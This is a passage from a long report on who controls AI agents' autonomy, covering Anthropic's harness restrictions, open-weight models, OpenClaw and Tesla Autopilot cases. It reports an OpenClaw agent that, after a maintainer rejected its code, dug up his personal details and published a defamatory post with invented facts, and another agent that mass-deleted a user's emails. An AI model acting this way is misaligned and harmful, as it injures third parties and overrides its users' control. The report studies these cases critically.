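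A harness can greatly affect the model developer's costs because it resends the history with every call. If the history averages 50,000 tokens over 40 calls, the model receives two million tokens. The developer can avoid most of the repeated work through prompt caching, which means storing the processed text and reusing it, but this works only if the beginning of the text stays the same. A harness that puts the current time at the top of each request prevents this reuse. Anthropic built Claude Code to make good use of caching, and Cherny complained that outside tools bypassed it.

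Critics thought the real reason was money. David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, accused Anthropic of trying to "force devs into Claude Code". In *Anthropic blocks third-party tools using Claude Code OAuth tokens* (adthal), one reply to the caching argument was that caching couldn't explain the price difference between the Pro and Max plans, and that this looked like an attempt to lock customers in.

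The shortage was real. In *The Pulse*, Gergely quotes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as saying in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen something closer to 80-fold. But how Anthropic used its new capacity supports the critics. That month it rented a data centre with more than 220,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits, while planning to charge users of outside harnesses API prices. The shortage probably explains why Anthropic acted when it did, but its commercial interests explain why it favoured its own product.

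OpenAI made the opposite choice. On 2 May its CEO, Sam Altman, posted that "you can sign in to openclaw with your chatgpt account now", according to Claw Times. OpenAI had already hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger. OpenAI also supports the use of ChatGPT subscriptions in Zed's own agent. 0dev's *OpenAI Clarifies Codex Limits* reports that OpenAI acts against people who turn subscriptions into API access and share or resell it, but not against those who sign in to supported tools such as Pi and OpenCode.

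### Autonomy was not the stated reason

Neither Shihipar nor Cherny said the restrictions were imposed because outside agents acted too freely. If that had been the concern, Anthropic would have had little reason to leave the API open to the same tools. An OpenClaw user who paid by the token could still let an agent run all night without approvals, and a Claude Code subscriber could skip nearly all checks by choosing bypassPermissions.

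Charging by the token still affects autonomy indirectly, because an agent that runs all day uses far more tokens than a person typing questions. But the charge depends on how much text the model processes, not on who supervises it, so the invoice agent costs about the same to process 200 invoices whether the clerk approves every payment or none.

Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* describes an analyst whose personal assistant in OpenClaw would have cost $25 to $50 a day to run on Claude after the April email. The analyst kept OpenClaw but switched to Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model, which cut the cost by a factor of about 20. Anthropic's rule changed which model the assistant used, but nothing in the analyst's account suggests that the rule made the assistant ask for approval more often.

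### What Anthropic can see through the API

Anthropic usually can't tell how autonomously agents run in other companies' harnesses, which would make it harder to limit their autonomy. For its February 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude examine 998,481 tool calls, each in the context of its own request. It had no reliable way to group these requests into agent sessions, although it could do so for Claude Code.

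Suppose two invoice agents each ask to pay a bill for 2,300 euros. One harness holds the payment for three hours until a clerk approves it, and the other pays immediately. Both harnesses then send Anthropic the same text, with the result "payment sent". The first harness sends it later, but a slow bank could also cause that delay. If the clerk had refused, the harness would probably have included the refusal in its next request, so Anthropic can sometimes see a refusal more easily than an approval.

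Anthropic can't always tell whether an action is real. When Claude orders a financial trade, Anthropic doesn't know whether the trade goes through, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were tests.

In Anthropic's manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it judged from context that no human was involved in a call. Apparent human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic can therefore find out roughly where unsupervised work is common, but this is far from knowing the autonomy level of a particular customer's agent.

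A model's developer can learn more when it looks for coordinated activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how Anthropic caught the AI company MiniMax using Claude's outputs to train its own model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Traffic like that leaves a pattern on Anthropic's servers, but a clerk's approval happens in the employer's software and may leave no trace on those servers.

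Harnesses could report this information. Claude Code's telemetry includes which actions users accept and reject, according to 12 Grams of Carbon's *Anthropic Did Not Make a Mistake in Cutting Off Third-party Clients*. If the software firm attached a session number and a record of each approval to its requests, Anthropic would know much more about the agent's autonomy level. But Anthropic would have to trust the firm's records, and the employer might not want to share them. Anthropic has called for industry-wide research on linking requests while protecting privacy.

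### Whether high autonomy should require an approved harness

A developer could instead let its model run at high autonomy only in harnesses it has approved. 12 Grams of Carbon defends Anthropic's block on commercial grounds, arguing that a company may reasonably sell tokens at a loss to attract people to its own products. The safety argument is better, although it played little visible part in the dispute. The developer can't check through the API which limits a harness enforces, so it would have to inspect the harness before letting the agent work unsupervised.

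Code inspection like that of Cihon and colleagues could provide part of the method, though they don't argue that model developers should approve harnesses.

Anthropic already has a rule that resembles harness approval. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* requires a company that preinstalls Claude Code in its product to leave the program unmodified, and each user to sign in with their own account or key. The product therefore includes Claude Code's permission system, but it also includes the bypassPermissions mode, so approving a harness doesn't by itself cap the agent's autonomy. An approval rule would also have to specify which modes people may use.

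Critics object that such a rule would protect the developer's own product. Heinemeier Hansson said this of the January block, and OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, suggested a possible motive. He accepted that Anthropic could enforce its terms but saw the block as a hint that "models aren't sticky", meaning customers can easily switch to another company's model. A lab that also sells a harness has a reason to keep customers in it. If Anthropic decided which harnesses were safe enough, it would be judging its competitors' products.

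Anthropic itself argued against part of the idea in its February study, saying it was too early to require particular forms of oversight, such as human approval of every action. It recommended asking whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. That position still allows a requirement for logs and an off-switch, which competing harnesses could provide in different ways.

Enforcement would be harder. Anthropic often can't tell which agents run at high autonomy, so it might have to block every unapproved harness, including one that lets the clerk send each payment by hand. Some developers would disguise their harnesses as approved ones, as OpenCode's did. Some users would switch to another company's model, as the Forrester analyst did within days because of price alone, and Anthropic would then have no influence over their agents.

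The entrenchment objection is strong against a list of harnesses that the model developer alone picks. It is much weaker against published requirements that any harness can meet, especially if someone who doesn't sell a harness checks compliance. Even then, the employer can verify some things more easily than Anthropic can. For example, before connecting the invoice agent to real money, the employer can submit a test bill for 501 euros and see whether the payment waits for the clerk.

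## Open-weight models and open-source agent software

A developer can limit a model to approved harnesses only if it can refuse service to people who use other ones. Anthropic can do that because Claude runs only on its own servers and those of its cloud partners. A developer that publishes a model's trained parameters gives up this control, because people can download the model and run it in any harness they like. Many harnesses are also free to copy and edit.

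### Two kinds of openness

In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) calls a model open-weight if anyone can download and run its trained parameters, and open-source if the developer also releases the training data and code. Few developers release all three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, asks for. Withholding the data and code makes little difference to who controls autonomy, because a person needs only the parameters to run a model in their own harness.

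A harness is open-source if its licence lets anyone read, change and pass on the code. OpenClaw and OpenCode are open in this sense, and Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is closed. Either kind of harness can run either kind of model, which gives four combinations:

| Combination | Example | Who can set the ceiling | What the model developer can still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed model, closed harness | Copilot Cowork running on Claude | The agent developer, then the employer's administrators | Change the model or withdraw it |
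| Closed model, open harness | OpenClaw running on Claude | Whoever controls the machine that runs the harness | Change the model, withdraw it or raise its price |
| Open model, closed harness | The invoice agent, if the software firm switched to a downloaded model | The agent developer, then the employer's administrators | Nothing to copies already downloaded |
| Open model, open harness | OpenClaw running on a downloaded model | Whoever controls the machine that runs the harness | Nothing to copies already downloaded |

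With an open harness, who sets the agent's autonomy depends more on who controls the machine than on the licence. The licence lets the clerk edit their own copy of OpenClaw, but it doesn't give them access to a copy on the employer's server. If the IT department runs the agent there and doesn't let the clerk change the settings, the employer sets the agent's maximum autonomy, just as it would with a closed product. If the clerk installs OpenClaw on a personal laptop, the clerk is the deployer, administrator and end user.

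If the employer stops buying the firm's invoice agent and builds its own from OpenClaw and an open-weight model, it loses the 10,000-euro ceiling, which was part of the firm's code, and the 500-euro default. No upstream developer will restore either one, so the employer has to write its own approval rule and make sure that the clerk can't edit it.

### Whether open release ends the developer's say

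One could argue that a developer gives up all influence over autonomy when it releases a model:

1. The developer can't recall the copies.
2. Anyone with a copy can run it without an approval step.
3. Further training can remove the model's habit of asking.
4. So the developer sets nothing.

All three premises are true. The first marks the real difference between open-weight and closed models. Anthropic could cut off Windsurf's access to Claude, but no developer could cut off a firm that has the model on its own disks. The second also applies to closed models, since a firm that pays for Claude through the API can already run it with no approval step.

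The conclusion is still too strong. Although the developer can't impose a ceiling on autonomy after release, it may affect the level at which people actually run the model, because they can use the model without changing it.

Most people who download an open-weight model probably keep its trained behaviour. Word users in Spool's survey rarely changed their settings, and retraining a model is much harder than ticking a box, although people who download models are presumably more technical. A software firm that builds an invoice agent on an open-weight model will normally inherit the model's tendency to query, or not query, a changed bank account. The developer's training therefore still acts as a default, but it doesn't restrain someone who wants an agent that never asks for approval.

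### Hosts and licences

Hosting companies can also impose limits, because the largest open-weight models don't fit on ordinary computers. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 1.1 terabytes at one byte each, while a good laptop has perhaps 64 gigabytes of memory. Many people who use a model of that size will therefore rent access from a hosting company. The host can write terms of use, ask customers who they are and close accounts, much as Anthropic can.

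Like Anthropic, the host sees requests but not the approvals. Its threat to cut off a customer is weaker than Anthropic's, because the customer can look for the same model at another host instead of switching to a different one. If one host forbids agents from making unsupervised payments and its competitors don't, the rule will mostly move customers to those competitors. The host sets these limits, and the model's developer sets them only for customers who use its own servers.

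Licences work best on firms that the developer can find. If a model's licence forbids payments without human approval, a firm that sells software built on the model would probably comply, because the developer could sue it. Someone running the model at home under a false name has little reason to follow the licence.

A developer that adds such a clause also has to give up the open-source label. The Open Source Initiative's definition forbids discrimination against any field of endeavour, so an open-source licence can't restrict unsupervised payments. OpenClaw uses the permissive MIT licence, which doesn't limit autonomy. Such projects may also face less legal pressure, since EU liability law exempts some free and open-source software.

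### What developers choose to release

A developer has the most influence before release, when it decides whether to publish a model's weights. It can test how the model behaves without supervision and keep the weights private if the results are bad. Governments could take that decision away from developers, but the US government has so far left it with them. According to Mozilla, the government debated banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and a major US lab resumed releasing open weights around the same time.

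How much this decision matters depends on how soon someone else releases a comparable model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this with an index that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
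| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 71 days | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 130 days | – |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 95 days | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (2026) | 175 days | 177 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

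Other measures give similar or somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete, and calculates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. Barry puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

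If Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September only for harnesses it had approved, anyone who wanted a model with the same score and no such condition would have had to wait until 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A single developer's ceiling at a given level of capability may therefore be effective for only a few months. It could be effective for longer in some kinds of work, because models with equal index scores may differ in how well they match invoices or find security holes. Raschka points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case a company that delays its own release gains more time than the table suggests.

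### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, a free program that runs an agent on the user's own computer, shows what happens to defaults when the harness is open. Users message it through apps such as Signal, Telegram or Discord, and it passes the work to a model such as Claude, OpenAI's GPT or DeepSeek. People connect it to their email, calendars and other accounts, and can add "skills", files that explain how to do further tasks.

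Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Warelay. By 2 March 2026, GitHub users had given the project 247,000 stars and forked it 47,700 times. Stars are bookmarks, so they are a weak measure of how many people run the program. A fork is a separate copy of the code, and its owner can change any permission rule in it. Tencent and Z.ai, two Chinese technology companies, have announced services based on OpenClaw.

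OpenClaw's defaults are far more permissive than those of the coding agents. According to its documentation, commands run on the user's machine without approval prompts unless the user tightens the settings. OpenClaw calls this "intentional UX" (user experience). The sandbox is also off by default, which OpenClaw explains by saying that the program is intended as a personal assistant for one trusted operator. When version 2.0 came out in August 2026, the technology news site The Register criticised it for still not enabling the sandbox automatically.

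By default, the harness doesn't ask before it runs a command, so any pause has to come from the model. Some people think this is the whole attraction. Dania Durnas of Aikido Security argued that making OpenClaw safer by removing its powers leaves the user with "ChatGPT with extra steps".

Krebs on Security (2026) describes an example of this risk. Meta's director of AI safety found her OpenClaw agent mass-deleting emails from her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on, even though she was its deployer, administrator and end user and knew more about AI safety than almost any other customer would.

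Users can lower the autonomy level. OpenClaw has approval prompts and lists of permitted commands, and a built-in audit warns about risky settings. According to its documentation, the approvals don't cover every way one program can load another. Claude Code's text-matching rules have a similar gap.

A deployer can also limit OpenClaw from outside. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes NemoClaw, which runs the agent in a sandbox with a policy on file and network access. If the agent tries to reach a site not listed in the policy, NemoClaw intercepts the request and the operator decides whether to allow it. An employer could use this to cap the agent's autonomy, which OpenClaw itself doesn't do, as long as employees can't start a second copy outside NemoClaw.

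### China's limits on OpenClaw

In March 2026 Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw at government agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, including on office computers. They cited security risks such as data leaks and unauthorised deletion.

The Chinese government couldn't recall OpenClaw or change its defaults, but it set a ceiling on autonomy by telling organisations under its authority what to run. Those organisations control their office computers, so they can enforce the order about as well as any employer can enforce a software ban.

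The restriction limited the product more than its autonomy level, because an office barred from running OpenClaw couldn't run it even with every approval requirement turned on. Local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced support for businesses built around OpenClaw, so the restriction didn't amount to a national policy against such agents.

### The MJ Rathbun case

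A month earlier, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun had published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that agents had been flooding open-source projects with poor contributions. Matplotlib had responded by requiring every new piece of code to have a human behind it who could show that they understood it.

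The agent proposed a small speed improvement in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026), a label Matplotlib reserves for beginners' issues. Shambaugh had spent longer writing up the issue than he would have spent making the change himself, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. He closed the agent's request as a matter of routine.

The agent then went through his past contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him and wrote a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting a "little fiefdom". The post presented invented details as facts. The agent published it on its blog and linked to it from the code discussion. It later published an apology and continued submitting code to other projects.

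Shambaugh found from the agent's GitHub records that it had worked for 59 hours without a long break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, though a person could still have sent occasional instructions.

The operator eventually came forward in an anonymous statement, which Shambaugh published. They called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They ran OpenClaw on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept their personal data away from the agent. They also switched between several models from different providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

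The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, submit the fixes, respond to comments, and schedule nearly all of this itself. They had also told it to blog often, so that they could read about its work instead of getting messages. The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent told them about a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

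The operator said they didn't order the attack or read the post before the agent published it. Their statement includes the words "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally.

The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, the file in which OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down and to support free speech. The agent was also supposed to try to work things out first and ask only if it got stuck. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, and its "only real rule" was against being an asshole or leaking private information. OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator didn't know when the lines about standing down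 and free speech were added.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He was the target of the attack, but he set out the evidence on each side. The operator was anonymous, and nobody could check their story.

The agent kept running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology, which began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it stopped being active on GitHub. By then people had read the post, and about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh had seen sided with the agent.

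### Who set MJ Rathbun's level

If the operator's account is roughly true, the operator set the level. The agent was at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, with a user who read a log and could have switched it off. It had brought comments to the operator's attention until the operator told it to stop asking. That short instruction was apparently enough to change its behavior without retraining the model.

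OpenClaw's developers made it easy for the operator to let the agent publish without review, because they had chosen a default with no approval prompts. They also invite the agent, in the standard SOUL.md, to rewrite that file. That may have affected what the agent did, but the operator had already let it publish without review.

The model developers had the least influence, even though some of the models may have been closed. Each developer could have trained its model to refuse to write the post, and Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT and Claude would have refused on their websites. But a developer that noticed a problem could have cut off only its own model, and the operator already had others set up. Rotating between providers gave the operator much of the independence that a downloaded model would have given.

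If the operator ordered the attack, which is less likely, the agent was less autonomous that day because its user was directing it. The operator still decided how closely to direct it. If a human had written everything, however, there would be no autonomy level to explain.

The operator's one precaution, the sandbox, kept the agent away from the operator's own files but left it free to publish things about other people. NemoClaw's standard policy might not have prevented this, because it permits access to GitHub, where the agent submitted its code and managed its blog. The policy would probably have interrupted the agent's wider search for personal information, but an operator who had told the agent not to ask might well have approved the search.

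Matplotlib's maintainers did enforce a limit. They required a human in the loop and refused the agent's code, whatever the agent's operator preferred. A project can set such limits on its own code, just as a bank can on its own payments, but the maintainers had no control over the agent's blog.

Shambaugh concluded that no central party could shut down agents like this one, which run on free software that people have already installed on hundreds of thousands of computers. The person who deploys an agent is in theory responsible for it, but he wrote that in practice it was impossible to find out whose computer this one was running on. He has since called for rules that would make agents traceable to their operators, hold operators liable and require online platforms to help with enforcement. The operator in this case had complete control over the agent's autonomy level, and the public learned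 how that control was used only because the operator chose to come forward.

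## What driver-assistance cars show about maker and user control

MJ Rathbun's operator could choose any autonomy level for the agent. Drivers have less choice. They can turn a driver-assistance feature on or off, but the manufacturer decides how much of the driving it leaves to them. Tesla has sold such a feature, Autopilot, since 2015. Regulators, researchers and a jury have since examined what happens when drivers stop doing their part.

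### Levels that the manufacturer assigns

SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, divides driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | What the feature does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing continuous, though the car may warn or brake in an emergency | Drives |
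| 1 | Steers or controls the speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road, supervises and takes over whenever necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Need not watch, but takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions and can reach a safe stop by itself | Need not respond to anything |
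| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a typical driver could | Need not respond to anything |

Every feature from level 1 to level 4 has an operational design domain, the conditions its maker designed it for, such as motorways in dry weather. Levels 3 and 4 differ in why the user may have to drive. According to Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a level 3 user may have to drive "to maintain safety", but a level 4 user only "to reach your destination".

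SAE's level numbers don't match those of Feng and colleagues. A level 4 invoice agent on Feng and colleagues' scale asks the clerk who supervises it about each large bill, whereas the driver of an SAE level 2 car has to notice trouble without a prompt. The clerk's situation is closer to SAE's level 3, where the car prompts the driver when it needs help.

According to SAE, the manufacturer determines a feature's level and defines its proper use. The level expresses what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, and SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish it. How people use the feature doesn't change its level. Someone who ignores the road while cruise control is on "still has the role of driver, even while s/he is neglecting it", and a level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the person who has to take over. A driver who stops watching a level 2 system is misusing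 it, but this doesn't make it level 4 because the car still can't handle everything a level 4 car could.

By the same rule, the invoice agent stays at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale even if the clerk approves every bill unread. Level 4 reflects the job the software firm designed for the clerk, whereas the earlier conclusion that such an agent is close to level 5 was based on how much of that job the clerk does. SAE's rule makes the driver's duties clear, but the level stays the same even if a manufacturer gives drivers a job that many of them will predictably do badly.

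### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

Tesla classes Autopilot as level 2. It combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), spent more than two years investigating whether Autopilot kept drivers attentive enough.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a review of 956 reported crashes. The agency set aside about half, mostly because it lacked data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot wasn't in use. The other 467 included 211 frontal collisions that an attentive driver had time to avoid or soften. In another 145, the car lost grip on a wet or slippery road, and in 111, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which misuse that the maker should have foreseen apparently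 played a part.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) provides the best evidence on attention, from a closer look at 143 of the frontal collisions. For 109 of them, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to someone watching the road. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for more than ten seconds in 19 of those. In 135 incidents with usable records, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had satisfied the checks Tesla used at the time to monitor attention.

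NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak attention checks with a very capable system. It criticised Autosteer for resisting and then switching off when a driver nudged the wheel, while the other systems it tested let the driver steer and then resumed. This gave drivers who wanted to keep Autosteer on a reason not to adjust the steering themselves.

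There is strong evidence that Tesla's checks failed to keep these drivers attentive, but these figures can't establish that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. NHTSA looked only at crashes, and people also crash while distracted in ordinary cars. It also couldn't calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla mostly receives data about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police.

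*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), a small study of ordinary driving, supports the same conclusion. Reagan and colleagues lent cars to 20 drivers for a month, and ten of them had a Volvo with a level 2 system. At first, those ten were about as attentive with the system on as when driving manually. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement with it on, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Ten drivers is very few, but the study followed the same people over time, so it is better evidence that attention fades with use than Anthropic's experiment with planted commands.

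### A recall by software update

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars in the United States with Autopilot, under the number 23V-838. It fixed them with a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the remedy:

- an optional setting that makes it more obvious when the driver has cancelled Autosteer;
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs on ordinary roads;
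- closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on;
- a one-week suspension for drivers who accumulate three or five "strikeouts", which are forced shutdowns after repeated inattention;
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in two of the models.

Four months later, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the remedy worked. It had already found 20 crashes involving updated cars, nine of them frontal collisions. Its test centre covered the cabin camera in cars with and without the update and found no difference in when the attention warnings began. The test result is more worrying than the crash count, because 20 crashes among two million cars are hard to interpret without knowing how many miles the cars were driven.

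The first item on the list was off by default in cars already on the road. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) objects that owners had to opt in and could easily reverse the change, and the test centre found that they could do so while driving. Because Tesla made this safety fix optional, few owners will have turned it on if they change settings about as rarely as the Word users in Spool's survey. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy", according to Fortune (2024).

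The update reached 2,007,492 cars, almost 99% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Tesla could therefore have used it to make the optional setting compulsory for nearly every driver.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes a well-known Autopilot crash, and neither side disputed most of the facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along a rural two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on such roads. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62, which overrode Autopilot's limit but left the automatic steering on. A dashboard message warned him that the cruise control would not brake.

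McGee then dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The road ended in a T-junction. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it didn't warn him about any of them or brake. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the crash. The Tesla ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo suffered serious injuries.

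McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later testified that he knew the car wasn't self-driving and that watching for stop signs was his job. He also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked one. Both sides agreed that he had failed to do what the driver of a level 2 car must do.

The case against Tesla rested largely on what it had allowed McGee to do. Its manual said Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let him use it on the road where he crashed. In about three months of owning the car, he had already had 23 strikeouts. After a strikeout he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash he had had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla's systems had recorded all of this, but the company hadn't significantly restricted his use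 of the feature. Under the suspension rule Tesla introduced in 2023, he would probably have lost access to Autopilot well before the crash.

Tesla also had good arguments. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have looked for his phone even in a car without Autopilot, and that blocking Autopilot on that road wouldn't have stopped him from speeding. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without using Autopilot.

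Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash by blaming the driver, who had been drinking. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025) describes Benavides as the first such trial in which the victim was outside the car. Blaming the driver was a weaker defence there, because Benavides Leon and Angulo had neither agreed to use Autopilot nor ignored its warnings.

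In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts the compensation Tesla owes at $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026.

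Tesla's appeal is pending before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, filed a brief in July urging the court to throw out the verdict. It argues that the law shouldn't require carmakers to add features that aren't standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury mainly blamed the driver. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. With Tesla's compensation at $42.6 million, the limit would be about $128 million.

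The argument about punishment isn't very convincing as a general principle, because a company can deserve punishment for conduct that made it responsible for only a third of a crash. Whether Tesla does depends on what it knew and ignored. The Chamber's argument is more serious, since Tesla had few settled industry rules to follow in 2019. The appeals court may well reduce the award or order a new trial. But the jury accepted that McGee had misused a level 2 system and still assigned part of the fault to Tesla, which had let him keep misusing it.

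### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

NHTSA complained that the name "Autopilot" suggests the driver isn't in control, and noted that competitors prefer words like "assist" and "team". In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with that name and "Full Self-Driving", a more advanced feature that also needs constant supervision. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding against Tesla and threatened to suspend its licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there and avoided the suspension in February 2026.

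Tesla now sells the second feature as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". NHTSA is still investigating it, and in March 2026 moved one inquiry to the stage that typically precedes a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). That inquiry concerns poor visibility, such as fog and sun glare, and covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek. Another concerns 80 traffic violations, including running red lights. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reports that in April Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, acknowledged that millions of cars built from 2019 to early 2023 lack the equipment to drive unsupervised. Many of their owners had paid thousands of dollars for that ability.

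The names' effect on behaviour is less clear. McGee said Musk's statements hadn't influenced his purchase, and there was no evidence that he had seen Tesla's commercial, which was captioned as showing the car driving itself. He said his beliefs about Autopilot came from information in the car and probably from online videos. A name may still have encouraged other drivers to trust the system too much, but his case doesn't establish that.

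### Authorisation under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the manufacturer less of the decision. A company that wants its car to count legally as self-driving must apply to the government for authorisation. The company's intention still matters, but the car must also be able to drive safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. The authorisation specifies which features qualify and where and when they may operate.

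It also makes one company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for keeping the car up to the required standard. The government can fine that company or suspend the authorisation. In a car that may need a human to take over, the person at the controls becomes a "user-in-charge". If the car runs a red light while driving itself, that person hasn't committed the driving offence. They remain responsible for other things, such as insurance, and they lose the immunity if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so in time.

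This immunity wouldn't have helped McGee, because Autopilot requires a driver who watches the road and so couldn't qualify as self-driving. He would have remained fully responsible for his driving. The Act does little about inattentive level 2 drivers, although it bans marketing that could confuse people about whether a car drives itself, and makes breaking that ban an offence. The Act is also largely untested, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to implement all of it in the second half of 2027.

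The US system gives the maker more freedom at first. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla itself certified that the car met federal safety standards, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into that certification the same day, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Tesla can't assign passengers the job of supervising the driving, because they have no way to do it in a Cybercab.

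### Comparing the driver with the clerk

Much like McGee, a clerk who approves the 201st invoice without reading it has stopped doing a job that the design depends on. But the clerk can also raise the autonomy level itself, which McGee couldn't do. If the firm's settings let the clerk move the threshold from 500 to 50,000 euros, doing so isn't misuse. The closest thing in McGee's car was the accelerator, which let him override the 45 mph limit while the automatic steering stayed on.

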